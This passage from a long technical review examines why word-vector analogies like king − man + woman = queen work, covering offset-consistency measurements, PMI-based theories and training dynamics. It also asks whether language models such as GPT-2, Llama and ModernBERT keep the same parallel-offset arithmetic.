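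### Measuring the offsets directly

To separate the flaws of the test from the consistency of the offsets, Fournier and colleagues began by splitting the 3CosAdd score into parts. Write o₁ for the offset B − A and o₂ for the offset D − C. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is

(C + o₁) · D = C · D + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · C

The term C · D measures how close the two words of the pair are. The term o₁ · o₂ measures how well the two offsets agree, which the test was supposed to measure. The remaining term, o₁ · C, doesn't involve D. In the *king* and *queen* example above, the three terms are 9, 0.48 and 0, so about 95% of the score comes from closeness. With Google's word2vec vectors on BATS, closeness was again the largest part. Offset agreement was almost always smaller, but it was positive for all 40 relations.

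The calculation also helps to explain why the program keeps returning C. Rogers and colleagues had suspected that offsets are too short, as in the made-up example, but Fournier and colleagues found that they are about as long as the word vectors. The remaining explanation is the angle between offsets. When the word vectors have length 1 and the two offsets are equally long, a step covers more than half the distance only if the cosine between the offsets is greater than 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. The average cosine for inflection was only 0.295, or about 73 degrees, and it was lower still for the other types.

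Offsets are likely to be somewhat parallel even without a real relation between the words, so it is unclear how parallel they must be to count as evidence of one. Fournier and colleagues, drawing on Natalie Schluter's *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat* (2018), note that countries may occupy one region of the space and capitals another. Every offset from a country to a capital would then point roughly the same way, including the one from *France* to *Beijing*.

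They therefore compared real pairs with shuffled ones. For each relation they kept the starting words, mixed up the end words 50 times, and calculated how parallel the offsets were in each case. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two offsets from real pairs are more parallel than two from shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means there is no difference and 1 means that the real pairs always win. These are the averages for word2vec, with the consistency score for GloVe in the last column:

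| Type of relation | Average cosine, real pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Consistency, word2vec | Consistency, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.710 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.623 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.550 |

Inflectional relations pass the test easily, and derivational relations pass fairly well. For encyclopedic relations, most of the agreement in word2vec remains after the pairs are shuffled, so it comes largely from the positions of whole groups of words. When Fournier and colleagues paired words from unrelated encyclopedic categories, the average cosine was 0.260, higher than for the real relations. Lexicographic relations do barely better than chance, which isn't surprising because there is no obvious reason the step from *sofa* to *couch* should resemble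 the step from any other word to its synonym.

The encyclopedic figure of 0.559 is an average over ten relations as different as capitals, animal sounds and gender. The offsets for gender, including the famous one from *king* to *queen*, could be much more or much less consistent than that average.

Measuring the consistency of offsets directly also changes some of the rankings. On the standard test, word2vec does better on encyclopedic relations than on derivation (19.8% against 15.8%), but its offsets are more consistent for derivation. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge, has the most consistent offsets of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared, but it scores 36.0% for inflection on the standard test, against 68.6% for word2vec.

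If a relation has a common direction, averaging the offsets of many word pairs gives a more reliable estimate of it than one pair's offset, even when the individual offsets agree only weakly. Suppose that any two offsets for a relation have a cosine of 0.295. The average of ten such offsets would then have a cosine of about 0.49 with the offset of an eleventh pair, because the parts the ten don't share tend to cancel out. This fits what Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013, when averaging ten example pairs instead of using one raised the accuracy of their best vectors by about ten percentage points. In the 2025 re-test, averaging over several pairs raised GloVe's score on BATS from 34.8% to 42.9%.

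The arithmetic is therefore partly real, but much weaker than a score of 65.6% or 75% suggests. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than chance would produce. They also warn that a theory of why 3CosAdd succeeds may end up explaining the quirks of the test, since parallel offsets contribute little to its success. A theory of word vectors has to explain the weak common direction, and why it is so much clearer for *walk* and *walked* than for *sofa* and *couch*.

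## Why word vectors have parallel differences

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other, with no training on analogies, so a common direction in the offsets must come from those frequencies and from how training compresses them. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2014, and most start from the finding that word2vec approximates a table of PMI values.

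### Word2vec as a compressed PMI table

Levy and Goldberg proved this in a second paper from 2014, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Take a target word w and a neighbour c, and write x for the dot product of their vectors. The pair turns up as real neighbours in proportion to p(w, c). It turns up as noise in proportion to k p(w) p(c), where k is the number of noise words for each real pair. The part of the training objective that involves this pair is therefore

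p(w, c) log σ(x) + k p(w) p(c) log σ(−x)

This is largest where its derivative is zero, which means that

p(w, c) (1 − σ(x)) = k p(w) p(c) σ(x)

Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) = eˣ, it follows that eˣ = p(w, c) / (k p(w) p(c)). Taking logarithms gives

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

For *cherry* and *pie*, which had a PMI of 3.0 in the small corpus above, the ideal dot product with five noise words would be 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. If every pair reached its ideal value, multiplying all the target vectors by all the neighbour vectors would reproduce the whole PMI table, shifted down by log k. Matrix factorisation means writing a large table as the product of two smaller ones. Word2vec does this implicitly, because it never builds the large table.

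The proof assumes that training can adjust each dot product separately. This is far from true, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10 billion pairs, while two sets of 300-dimensional vectors contain only 60 million numbers. The proof also assumes that the program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec first raises the frequencies to the power of 3/4. The proof alone doesn't explain analogies, because a PMI table with no parallelograms could be factorised just as well.

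### The ratio condition

Pennington and colleagues suggested the missing link when they designed GloVe. On their account, *man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen* because

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

for every word x in the vocabulary, where p(x | king) is the probability that a word near *king* is x. For a word like *food* both ratios should be close to 1. For *she* both should be well below 1. If *she* makes up 0.2% of the words near *king* and 0.8% of those near *queen*, and 0.5% of the words near *man*, then it has to make up 2% of the words near *woman*.

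The parallelogram follows in a few lines. By the definition of PMI,

PMI(x, king) = log [ p(x | king) / p(x) ]

and likewise for *queen*. Subtracting one from the other cancels p(x):

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = log [ p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ]

The same holds for *man* and *woman*. If the two ratios are equal for every x, then the row for *king* minus the row for *queen* equals the row for *man* minus the row for *woman* in every column. In the example, the entry for *she* is log 0.25 = −1.39 in both differences.

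Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the result carries over to the short vectors if those vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly. Let v be (king − queen) − (man − woman), now computed from the word vectors. The dot product of v with every neighbour vector is zero, since the log k terms also cancel. Unless the neighbour vectors all lie in a smaller subspace, only the zero vector has this property, so v = 0 and the offsets are identical. The same argument in reverse shows that identical offsets imply equal ratios.

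The ratio condition is therefore another form of the parallelogram, and it doesn't explain why language should satisfy it. The condition can't hold exactly, because *King* is also a surname and *Queen* is also a rock band, while *man* and *woman* have no corresponding uses.

### A random walk through topics

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) also pointed out in *RAND-WALK* that approximation errors could in principle have ruined the analogies. When they fitted dot products to PMI values from Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. Comparing a candidate answer with the three question words takes six dot products, and the best answer usually beats the runner-up by less than the errors involved.

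Their solution starts with a model of how text comes about. A "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, drifts slowly through a space of d dimensions. At each step it produces a word w with probability proportional to exp(c · w), so words that point towards the current topic are more likely. Neighbouring words come from almost the same c. Averaging over all directions that c can take gives, approximately,

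log p(w) = |w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) = |w + w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

where Z is a constant. To get the PMI, subtract log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w, w′). Since |w + w′|² − |w|² − |w′|² = 2 w · w′, the result is

PMI(w, w′) = w · w′ / d

Unlike Levy and Goldberg's proof, this one works for short vectors.

Arora and colleagues then took the ratio condition as given, apart from noise, and asked why the noise does so little damage. For every word x in the vocabulary, the dot product of x's vector with the offset between *king* and *queen* should match the logarithm of the ratio for x. Their Wikipedia vocabulary therefore gives 68,430 noisy equations for the 300 unknown coordinates of the offset, so most of the noise averages out. According to their theorem, the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of words, which would make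 it about 15 times smaller here. This averaging would also explain why short vectors do better on analogies than long ones. The usual explanation, that smaller models generalise better, doesn't work because the training objective has nothing to do with analogies.

All this requires the word vectors to point fairly evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues found some support for this when they tried 1,000 random directions. The sum that the model treats as the constant Z mostly stayed within 10% of its average. But Ethayarajh and colleagues cite later experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread. Korchinski and colleagues object that a perfectly even spread would make all the main directions of the PMI table equally strong, whereas in real text their strengths vary widely. They also find it implausible that the shape of the space of meanings would be independent of relations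 like the one between *king* and *queen*.

### Distances and paraphrases

Ethayarajh and colleagues made no assumption about how the vectors are spread. They looked at the sides of the parallelogram instead, using a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, the squared distance between two words is a constant minus their csPMI, up to a scaling factor. For *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* to form a parallelogram, opposite sides must have the same length, so *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, and *king* and *man* must have the same csPMI as *queen* and *woman*. The four vectors must also lie in one plane.

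Across the 14 categories of the Google set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs (correlation −0.70). For common countries and their capitals, the variance was 0.3 and the accuracy 95.4%, while for currencies the variance was 4.0 and the accuracy 9.2%. This is suggestive, but rare pairs have less reliable counts and vectors, which alone might produce both the higher variance and the wrong answers. The typical currency pair occurred together only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for those country-capital pairs.

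Besides exact reproduction, the theorem requires several idealised conditions, including that every word has the same probability of appearing near another occurrence of itself. Fournier and Dunbar doubt that the four words' vectors usually lie in one plane, because real offsets are far from parallel.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, complained that csPMI lacks a clear motivation and tried to start from meaning. In their terms, *king* paraphrases the pair {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* are distributed like the words around places where *man* and *royal* both appear. An analogy then says that one pair paraphrases another. For the usual example, passages that contain both *queen* and *man* should have the same surrounding words as passages that contain both *king* and *woman*. They proved that the rows of the PMI table satisfy

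queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error measures how much the surrounding words differ between the two kinds of passage. The dependence error arises because the words within each pair don't occur independently of each other. The log k terms cancel because each pair has two words, so the shift in word2vec doesn't harm analogies. For short vectors, the argument also requires that compressing the table roughly preserves sums.

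The equation is always true when all its terms are defined, so it explains an analogy only if the errors are small. Fournier and Dunbar measured these errors in 100 million characters of Wikipedia text, for the pairs that BATS analogies imply. Only 16% of the pairs ever occurred together within a window of five words. The errors are undefined for the rest, yet vectors trained with the same window did about as well as expected on BATS. Allen and Hospedales had foreseen the missing counts and assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid them, but evidently this isn't necessary for the vectors to solve analogies.

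Where the errors could be calculated, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased one side of an analogy. If small paraphrase errors explained the program's success, the other side of the analogy should have ranked near the top. Its average rank was worse than one million in 29 of the 30 categories they report. A rank of one million is still in the top 1%, so the paraphrases may have some value. But the analogy program has to pick one word out of the whole vocabulary, and a signal this weak can't explain how it picks the right one.

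### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues set out to derive the ratio condition instead of assuming it. In their model each word is a list of d attributes with two possible values, +1 and −1, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine. At first every combination of attributes is a word, so there are 2ᵈ words. Each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others, which means that their effects multiply:

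p(i, j) = p(i) p(j) × F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d

Each factor F depends only on the values that words i and j have for one attribute. If both values are equally common, F is 1 + s when the two words have the same value and 1 − s when they don't. The strength s lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between attributes. The ratio condition holds because *king* and *queen* differ only in gender, so every factor except the one for gender cancels from p(x | king) / p(x | queen), and the same factor is left for *man* and *woman*.

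Let royalty have a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2, in a language of four words. Royalty then contributes a factor of 1.6 or 0.4, and gender a factor of 1.2 or 0.8. *Man* and *woman* agree on royalty but differ in gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance would predict. Here are all the ratios:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
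| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Taking logarithms turns 1.92, 1.28, 0.48 and 0.32 into PMI values of 0.65, 0.25, −0.73 and −1.14. Now compare the two offsets for royalty, with and without the logarithm:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king − man, ratios | −1.44 | −0.96 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| queen − woman, ratios | −0.96 | −1.44 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
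| king − man, PMI | −1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| queen − woman, PMI | −1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The offsets are identical for PMI and only similar for the ratios. The reason is that the logarithm turns a product of independent effects into a sum. For any one attribute, with values a and b for the two words,

log F = δ + η(a + b) + γab

where δ, η and γ are constants that depend on the attribute. (η is zero if both values are equally common.) For a fixed neighbour, b is fixed too, and log F is a straight-line function of a. Changing a from −1 to +1 therefore adds the same amount, 2(η + γb), whatever the word's other attributes are. This makes the parallelograms exact for any number of attributes and any strengths.

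The formula also shows how few dimensions the vectors need. In the example, γ is 0.69 for royalty and 0.20 for gender. If we give each word the square roots of these numbers as coordinates, with a plus or minus sign for its attributes, we get

man = (−0.83, −0.45), woman = (−0.83, 0.45), king = (0.83, −0.45), queen = (0.83, 0.45)

The PMI of two words is the dot product of their vectors minus 0.24. For instance, *man* and *woman* have a dot product of 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49, so their PMI is 0.25. *King* − *man* + *woman* is (0.83, 0.45), which is the vector for *queen*. If the vectors had only one coordinate, it would be royalty, the stronger attribute. *King* and *queen* would then have the same vector, and the analogy would have no unique answer. A language with eight attributes would have 256 words, but nine dimensions would be enough for its entire PMI table, one for each attribute and one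 for the constant.

Without the logarithm, the table also contains directions for products of attributes. In the four-word language, the one such direction is positive for *man* and *queen* and negative for *woman* and *king*. Vectors that include it no longer form a parallelogram, and *king* − *man* + *woman* is closer to *king* (distance 1.13) than to *queen* (1.39). The strength of a product direction is the product of its attributes' strengths, and vectors include the strongest directions first. When all attributes are about equally strong, the single attributes are stronger than the products, so vectors short enough to leave out the products still form parallelograms. When strengths vary a lot, as they seem to in real text, the product of two strong attributes (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) can be stronger than a weak single attribute (0.1), so vectors long enough to include the weak attribute also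 include the product.

### Why deleting the pairs does little harm

In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*, and the analogies still worked. This is hard to reconcile with a theory based on exact distances, because a pair that never occurs together has a csPMI of minus infinity, so its words should be infinitely far apart.

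This result would be expected in the model of Korchinski and colleagues. With 12 attributes, there are 4,096 words and nearly 17 million entries in the PMI table. Deleting the co-occurrences of all pairs that differ only in gender changes one entry in each row. *King* and *queen* still have different entries for thousands of other words that are more common near men or near women. The strength of each attribute's direction in the table grows in proportion to the number of words, 4,096, while the disturbance grows only with its square root, 64. Random noise in the entries averages out in the same way. This argument depends on a large vocabulary. In the four-word language, the same deletion would remove a quarter of the table.

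Karkada and colleagues found the same robustness in the vectors for months in their 2026 work on symmetry. They removed all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, and the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since *ski* occurs more often near *December* and *beach* near *August*. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not enough.

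### How the model does on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built vectors directly from co-occurrence tables for 10,000 words of Wikipedia and tested them on the Google questions. They added 0.01 to each ratio to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. As the model predicts, vectors from the logarithms did better than vectors from the ratios, and accuracy rose within the first few dimensions. They then set the entries for the tested pairs to zero, one category at a time and in all categories together. Accuracy hardly fell, except for vectors with many dimensions, because the later dimensions contained mostly noise.

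The assumption that every combination of attributes is a word is unrealistic. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, which removed about 98% of the table's entries, and added noise. The analogies still worked very well as long as the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

The model fits some of what is known about real offsets. *Walk* and *walked* differ in tense, and a change of tense probably affects the neighbouring words in much the same way for most verbs. Synonyms such as *sofa* and *couch* have no shared difference of this kind. But matching offsets have a cosine of 1 in the model, whereas the average for inflection in word2vec was about 0.3. The difference has to come from noise or from attributes that interact, and the tests on Wikipedia don't measure how much comes from each. They measure how often the right word is nearest, which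 depends on more than the offsets. Korchinski and colleagues mention that the model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form a hierarchy.

### What training learns, and in what order

The theories so far describe the PMI table or vectors that reproduce it. They don't predict which approximation word2vec learns when its vectors are too short to reproduce the table, and the choice of approximation greatly affects analogy scores. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words from the same roughly two billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec scored 68.0% on the Google set, while the vectors that approximate the PMI table with the smallest total squared error scored 8.4%.

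The trouble is that PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that hardly ever occur together. Such pairs have huge squared errors, so the approximation wastes most of its capacity on them. Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec objective with a simpler formula that is nearly the same for small dot products, and weighted the pairs so as to keep frequent words from dominating. In this version the vectors approximate a different table, with the entries

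M(i, j) = 2 (r − 1) / (r + 1)

where r is p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)), the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. M is close to the PMI when r is near 1, but it never leaves the range from −2 to 2:

| | Ratio r | PMI | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| information, data | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| cherry, pie | 20.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| cherry, data | 0.03 | −3.4 | −1.9 |
| a pair that never occurs | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

Approximating this table directly scored 66.3%, and training on the simplified objective scored 65.1%. These scores do not really conflict with the finding that logarithms help, because Korchinski's group added 0.01 to each ratio, which also limits the damage from rare pairs by keeping any logarithm from falling below −4.6.

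The simplified version has the advantage that its training can be solved with pen and paper. If the vectors start out very small, they grow along one direction of the table at a time, and each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. A direction of strength λ that starts at size s² takes a time of about

(1/λ) log(λ/s²)

to reach its full size. With a starting size of 0.0001, a direction of strength 2 takes about 5 units of time and a direction of strength 1 about 9. Each direction grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, so the training error falls in steps. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) had described similar stages in simple multi-layer networks, where broad distinctions such as animal and plant came before finer ones such as bird and fish.

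On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The hundredth had no obvious meaning. Real word2vec learned much the same directions, although they mixed a little during training.

None of these directions is simply "gender" or "past tense". Karkada and colleagues found that, within each category, the offsets for about 30 word pairs looked like random vectors with one shared component, which was mostly a combination of a few strong directions. As training added directions, the shared component first became clearer, and then noise began to obscure it. Analogy scores were higher in categories where it stood out more. This is probably the best available explanation of why offsets share a direction but are only weakly parallel.

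However, accuracy didn't always drop when the noise increased. Adding dimensions also moves other words further apart, so *Japan* + (*Paris* − *France*) may land further from *Tokyo* than before and still have *Tokyo* as its nearest word.

The exact solution requires a single set of vectors for targets and neighbours, whereas word2vec has two, and part of the derivation for random starting vectors is not yet fully rigorous. Karkada and colleagues also didn't test GloVe. But other work suggests that the details of the algorithm matter little. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) reports that a simple objective similar to word2vec's is enough to produce the parallel structure. The method was competitive with popular ones on analogies and trained 50 times faster.

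### What follows for deeper networks

If regularities in text cause the parallel differences, there is some reason to look for similar geometry in language models, which train on text with the same regularities. But none of the proofs covers a transformer. They concern one fixed vector per word and depend only on counts of word pairs, while a transformer also uses word order and combines many words at once. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to a simplified model of next-token prediction, in which concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the training data. It also notes that even for two-layer networks, the course of training is generally too complicated to solve.

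Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months, which also appears inside language models, by extending the theory from attributes with two values to continuous ones. The months form a circle if how often two of them occur together depends only on the time between them. In one of their examples, the prompt made clear that *May*, which is also a verb, meant the month, and the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. A theory of fixed vectors cannot predict this change across layers. It also does not explain the geometry that other researchers have found for hierarchies of concepts.

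A relation can also be represented simply without parallel offsets. In *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019), rotating the vectors solved analogies almost as accurately as adding an offset, and general linear transformations, which can stretch as well as rotate, did better than either. A single attention head in a transformer could apply such a transformation. A language model might therefore get from *France* to *Paris* without parallel offsets in its hidden states, and finding parallel offsets there wouldn't show that the model uses them.

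## Whether language models keep the same arithmetic

The direct way to find out is to give the old analogy test to newer models. Mahajan and colleagues did this with BATS and 3CosAdd, using the final hidden states of single words. Here are five of the thirteen models they compared:

| | All of BATS | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | 41.2% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
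| GloVe | 34.8% | 72.0% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 6.0% |
| word2vec | 32.3% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 23.0% | 27.1% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Two other open language models, Mistral and OLMo, also scored about 5%. OpenAI built ada as an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for search and comparison, so its score is weak evidence about the hidden states of an ordinary language model. Ada's lead came from word formation, and on encyclopedic relations such as capitals, GloVe scored more than twice as high as ada.

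The gap is far too large to be explained by GloVe's list of possible answers, which was somewhat shorter than the language models' list of about 80,000 words. A baseline that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of one of the question words was right 16% of the time with GloVe, less than half as often as 3CosAdd. With Llama 3 the baseline was right 6% of the time, and adding the offset lowered the score slightly, to 5%. Related words are evidently no longer close neighbours in Llama 3's final layer, and 3CosAdd depends heavily on closeness, so its 5% score doesn't measure how parallel the offsets are.

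### The wrong layer and too little context

Part of the problem is the choice of layer. Training shapes a left-to-right model's final hidden state to predict the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger that ends in "the deal was done" and one about an operation that ends in "the procedure was done". Just before *done*, their final hidden states may be close together, although the sentences mean quite different things.

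Layers before the final one usually do better on tests of meaning. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2 to 16 points on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) reports similar results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), the best layers were mostly among the last few, but not consistently the last. These experiments didn't involve analogies, so it is hard to say how much using a better layer would reduce Llama 3's deficit.

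Giving a model single words without context also causes problems. *Real* is the currency of Brazil, but nothing in the word alone indicates money. Feucht, Wallace and Bau put "You will have to pay in" before each word in the currency questions, and accuracy was much higher. For common capitals and nationalities, however, accuracy was slightly higher without any preceding text, so missing context can't be the whole explanation.

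The first word of a text may also be a source of error. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, noticed unusually large hidden states at that position in some models. In one of them, a measure they were testing worked about twice as well once they put a line break before the word. Averaging over the pieces of a long word may also cause error. If a left-to-right model splits *unhelpful* into *un* and *helpful*, the hidden state for *un* contains nothing about *helpful* but still makes up half of the average.

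Whole sentences give a very different picture. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests analogies between sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", without excluding the sentences in the question from the possible answers. In ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, the offsets between sentences that differed only in their subject had an average cosine of 0.89, while inflection in word2vec had an average of about 0.3. The paper's explanation is that a sentence's vector is roughly a sum with one term for each word in its role:

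actor-as-subject + see-as-verb + chef-as-object

If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one from the other cancels the terms they share. This regularity is real, but it is easier to achieve than the *king* and *queen* analogy, because replacing *actor* with *linguist* in two sentences involves the same two words each time, while *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* share no words.

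### A reusable offset in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the arithmetic inside a language model. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one solved example and then asked for the capital of Poland. Every layer adds its results to the hidden state, so applying the model's output table before the final layer shows which word the state would predict at that point. That word was *Poland* from layer 15 to layer 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 onward.

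The switch came from the feed-forward network in layer 19, the small network that follows attention. If x is the hidden state before this step and o is the network's output, the new hidden state is

x + o

When Merullo and colleagues saved the vector o and added it to a hidden state that represented *China*, the model's prediction changed to *Beijing*, so the vector was not specific to Poland. It worked as an offset for "capital of", much like *Warsaw* − *Poland* in word2vec, except that the model had produced it while answering a question.

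They tested such vectors in prompts with no hint of the task, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, and replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last six layers with the saved vector. The right capital city became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for the past tense in only 7.8%. Many failures were near misses, since the average rank of the right capital city improved from about tenth to about third. But in 37% of cases the capital-city vector had no real effect, and for Armenia the model output *Vienna*.

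In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the mechanism worked about as well for capitalising words but had weaker effects on capital cities and past tenses. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of it in relations where several words share an answer, such as countries and their official languages. An exact offset *o* couldn't work for these relations, because if *Chile* + *o* and *Argentina* + *o* both equalled *Spanish*, *Chile* and *Argentina* would have the same vector.

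The feed-forward networks also matter much less when the answer is already in the prompt. When the researchers removed 24 of them from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 17% on a task that required copying a colour word. On a version that also required capitalising the word, it fell by 73%, to about 1%. So this kind of addition at most helps a model recall certain things it learned in training, and it isn't a general method for solving analogies.

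### Looking through the heads that copy meaning

A hidden state has to store a word's spelling, its grammatical form and its position as well as its meaning. Information that has nothing to do with the analogy can spoil the arithmetic. Suppose each vector has two numbers for meaning and a third for something irrelevant:

Athens = (1, 1, 4), Greece = (1, 0, 0), China = (3, 0, 1), Beijing = (3, 1, 0)

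*Athens* − *Greece* + *China* is (3, 1, 5), which is closer to *Athens* (distance 2.2) than to *Beijing* (distance 5). Without the third number, the result is exactly *Beijing*.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau used parts of Llama 2 7B itself to decide what to keep. Each attention layer in a transformer consists of several heads, which look up information in other tokens independently of one another. Some heads specialise in copying from earlier in the prompt. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads copy the exact token. The method uses these heads as filters:

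1. A head has a value matrix V, which compresses a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and an output matrix O, which expands the result to 4,096 again. The product OV therefore extracts from a hidden state whatever this head would copy.
2. Add up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads. Call the sum L.
3. Run each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and take the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer.
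4. Multiply each hidden state by L.
5. Do the arithmetic with the results, so that L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) should be closest to L(Beijing).

Accuracy on capitals was 47% with the untransformed hidden states and 80% with L, which is about as accurate as the model's own answers when prompted with five solved examples. Summing the OV matrices of all the heads worked less well on most tasks than summing those of either specialised set, so the choice of heads matters. Feucht, Wallace and Bau could reduce the sum of 80 matrices to its 256 strongest directions, out of 4,096, without losing accuracy, even though the sum isn't restricted to a small subspace.

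The concept heads were less useful for most grammatical relations. *Code* and *coding* mean nearly the same thing and differ mainly in form, which a head that copies meaning may not capture. The 80 strongest token heads did better on these relations, for instance on *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. Plurals of nouns worked with both sets, perhaps because *cows* differs from *cow* in meaning as well as spelling. Verb forms such as *search* and *searches* worked only with the token heads. Even with the token heads, accuracy on some simple-looking relations, such as present participles, was lower than on capitals.

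Opposites failed with both. Feucht, Wallace and Bau point out that if *impossible* is the opposite of *possible*, then *possible* is also the opposite of *impossible*, so the same offset would have to lead both ways, which only an offset of zero can do. This explanation makes sense for pairs like *wish* and *regret*, but it is weaker for *likely* and *unlikely*, where an offset that means "add *un-*" could always run in the same direction. Relations in which many words share the same answer, such as a word and its first letter, also did poorly.

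The 80% can't be compared with scores on BATS or the Google set, because the program chose only among the words in the same task, usually a few dozen to a few hundred, while the programs in the older tests searched tens or hundreds of thousands. But this test was harder in one respect. The wrong answers were often words from the question, so the program evidently didn't exclude them. Without the exclusion rule, word2vec nearly always returned C, and a shorter list wouldn't have prevented that, since C would still be on it. For capitals, at least, the filtered offsets in Llama 2 seem to be parallel and long enough to bring the result closer to the answer than to C, which word2vec's offsets usually were not.

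### From a fixed offset to a linear map

Linear transformations can take the place of offsets in language models, as they can in word vectors. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues proposed describing each relation by a matrix and a vector. Let s be the hidden state of the subject, such as *Miles Davis*, in a middle layer. Let o be the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object, *trumpet*, after "Miles Davis plays the". Their approximation is

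o ≈ W s + b

with the same W and b for every musician. Strictly speaking this is an affine map, because of the added b, but researchers usually call it linear.

Researchers calculate W from about eight examples instead of training it to give the right answers. For each example, they calculate how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. W is the average of these Jacobians, and b is the average of o − Ws. In practice W comes out somewhat too small, so they multiply it by a constant. They also choose the layer that works best.

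A fixed offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged, so that o = s + b. Other matrices can do things that an offset can't. If *possible* is (1, 1) and *impossible* is (1, −1), a matrix that keeps the first number and reverses the sign of the second turns each word into the other. A matrix can also delete the numbers in which *Chile* and *Argentina* differ and send both to *Spanish*. But W is much more complex than an offset. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, an offset has 4,096 entries and W has nearly 17 million. A good linear map is therefore weaker evidence of word2vec-style arithmetic than a good offset would be.

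Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, used the relations in BATS to test which part of the map its predictions depend on. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the map's top prediction matches the model's own. For 14 relations of inflection and derivation in GPT-J, the full map reached 95% and the matrix without b reached 90%. The matrix handled irregular forms such as *child* and *children*, while adding a vector failed. For the other relations, the full map reached 61% and the matrix alone 40%, and adding a vector worked much better than it had for word forms.

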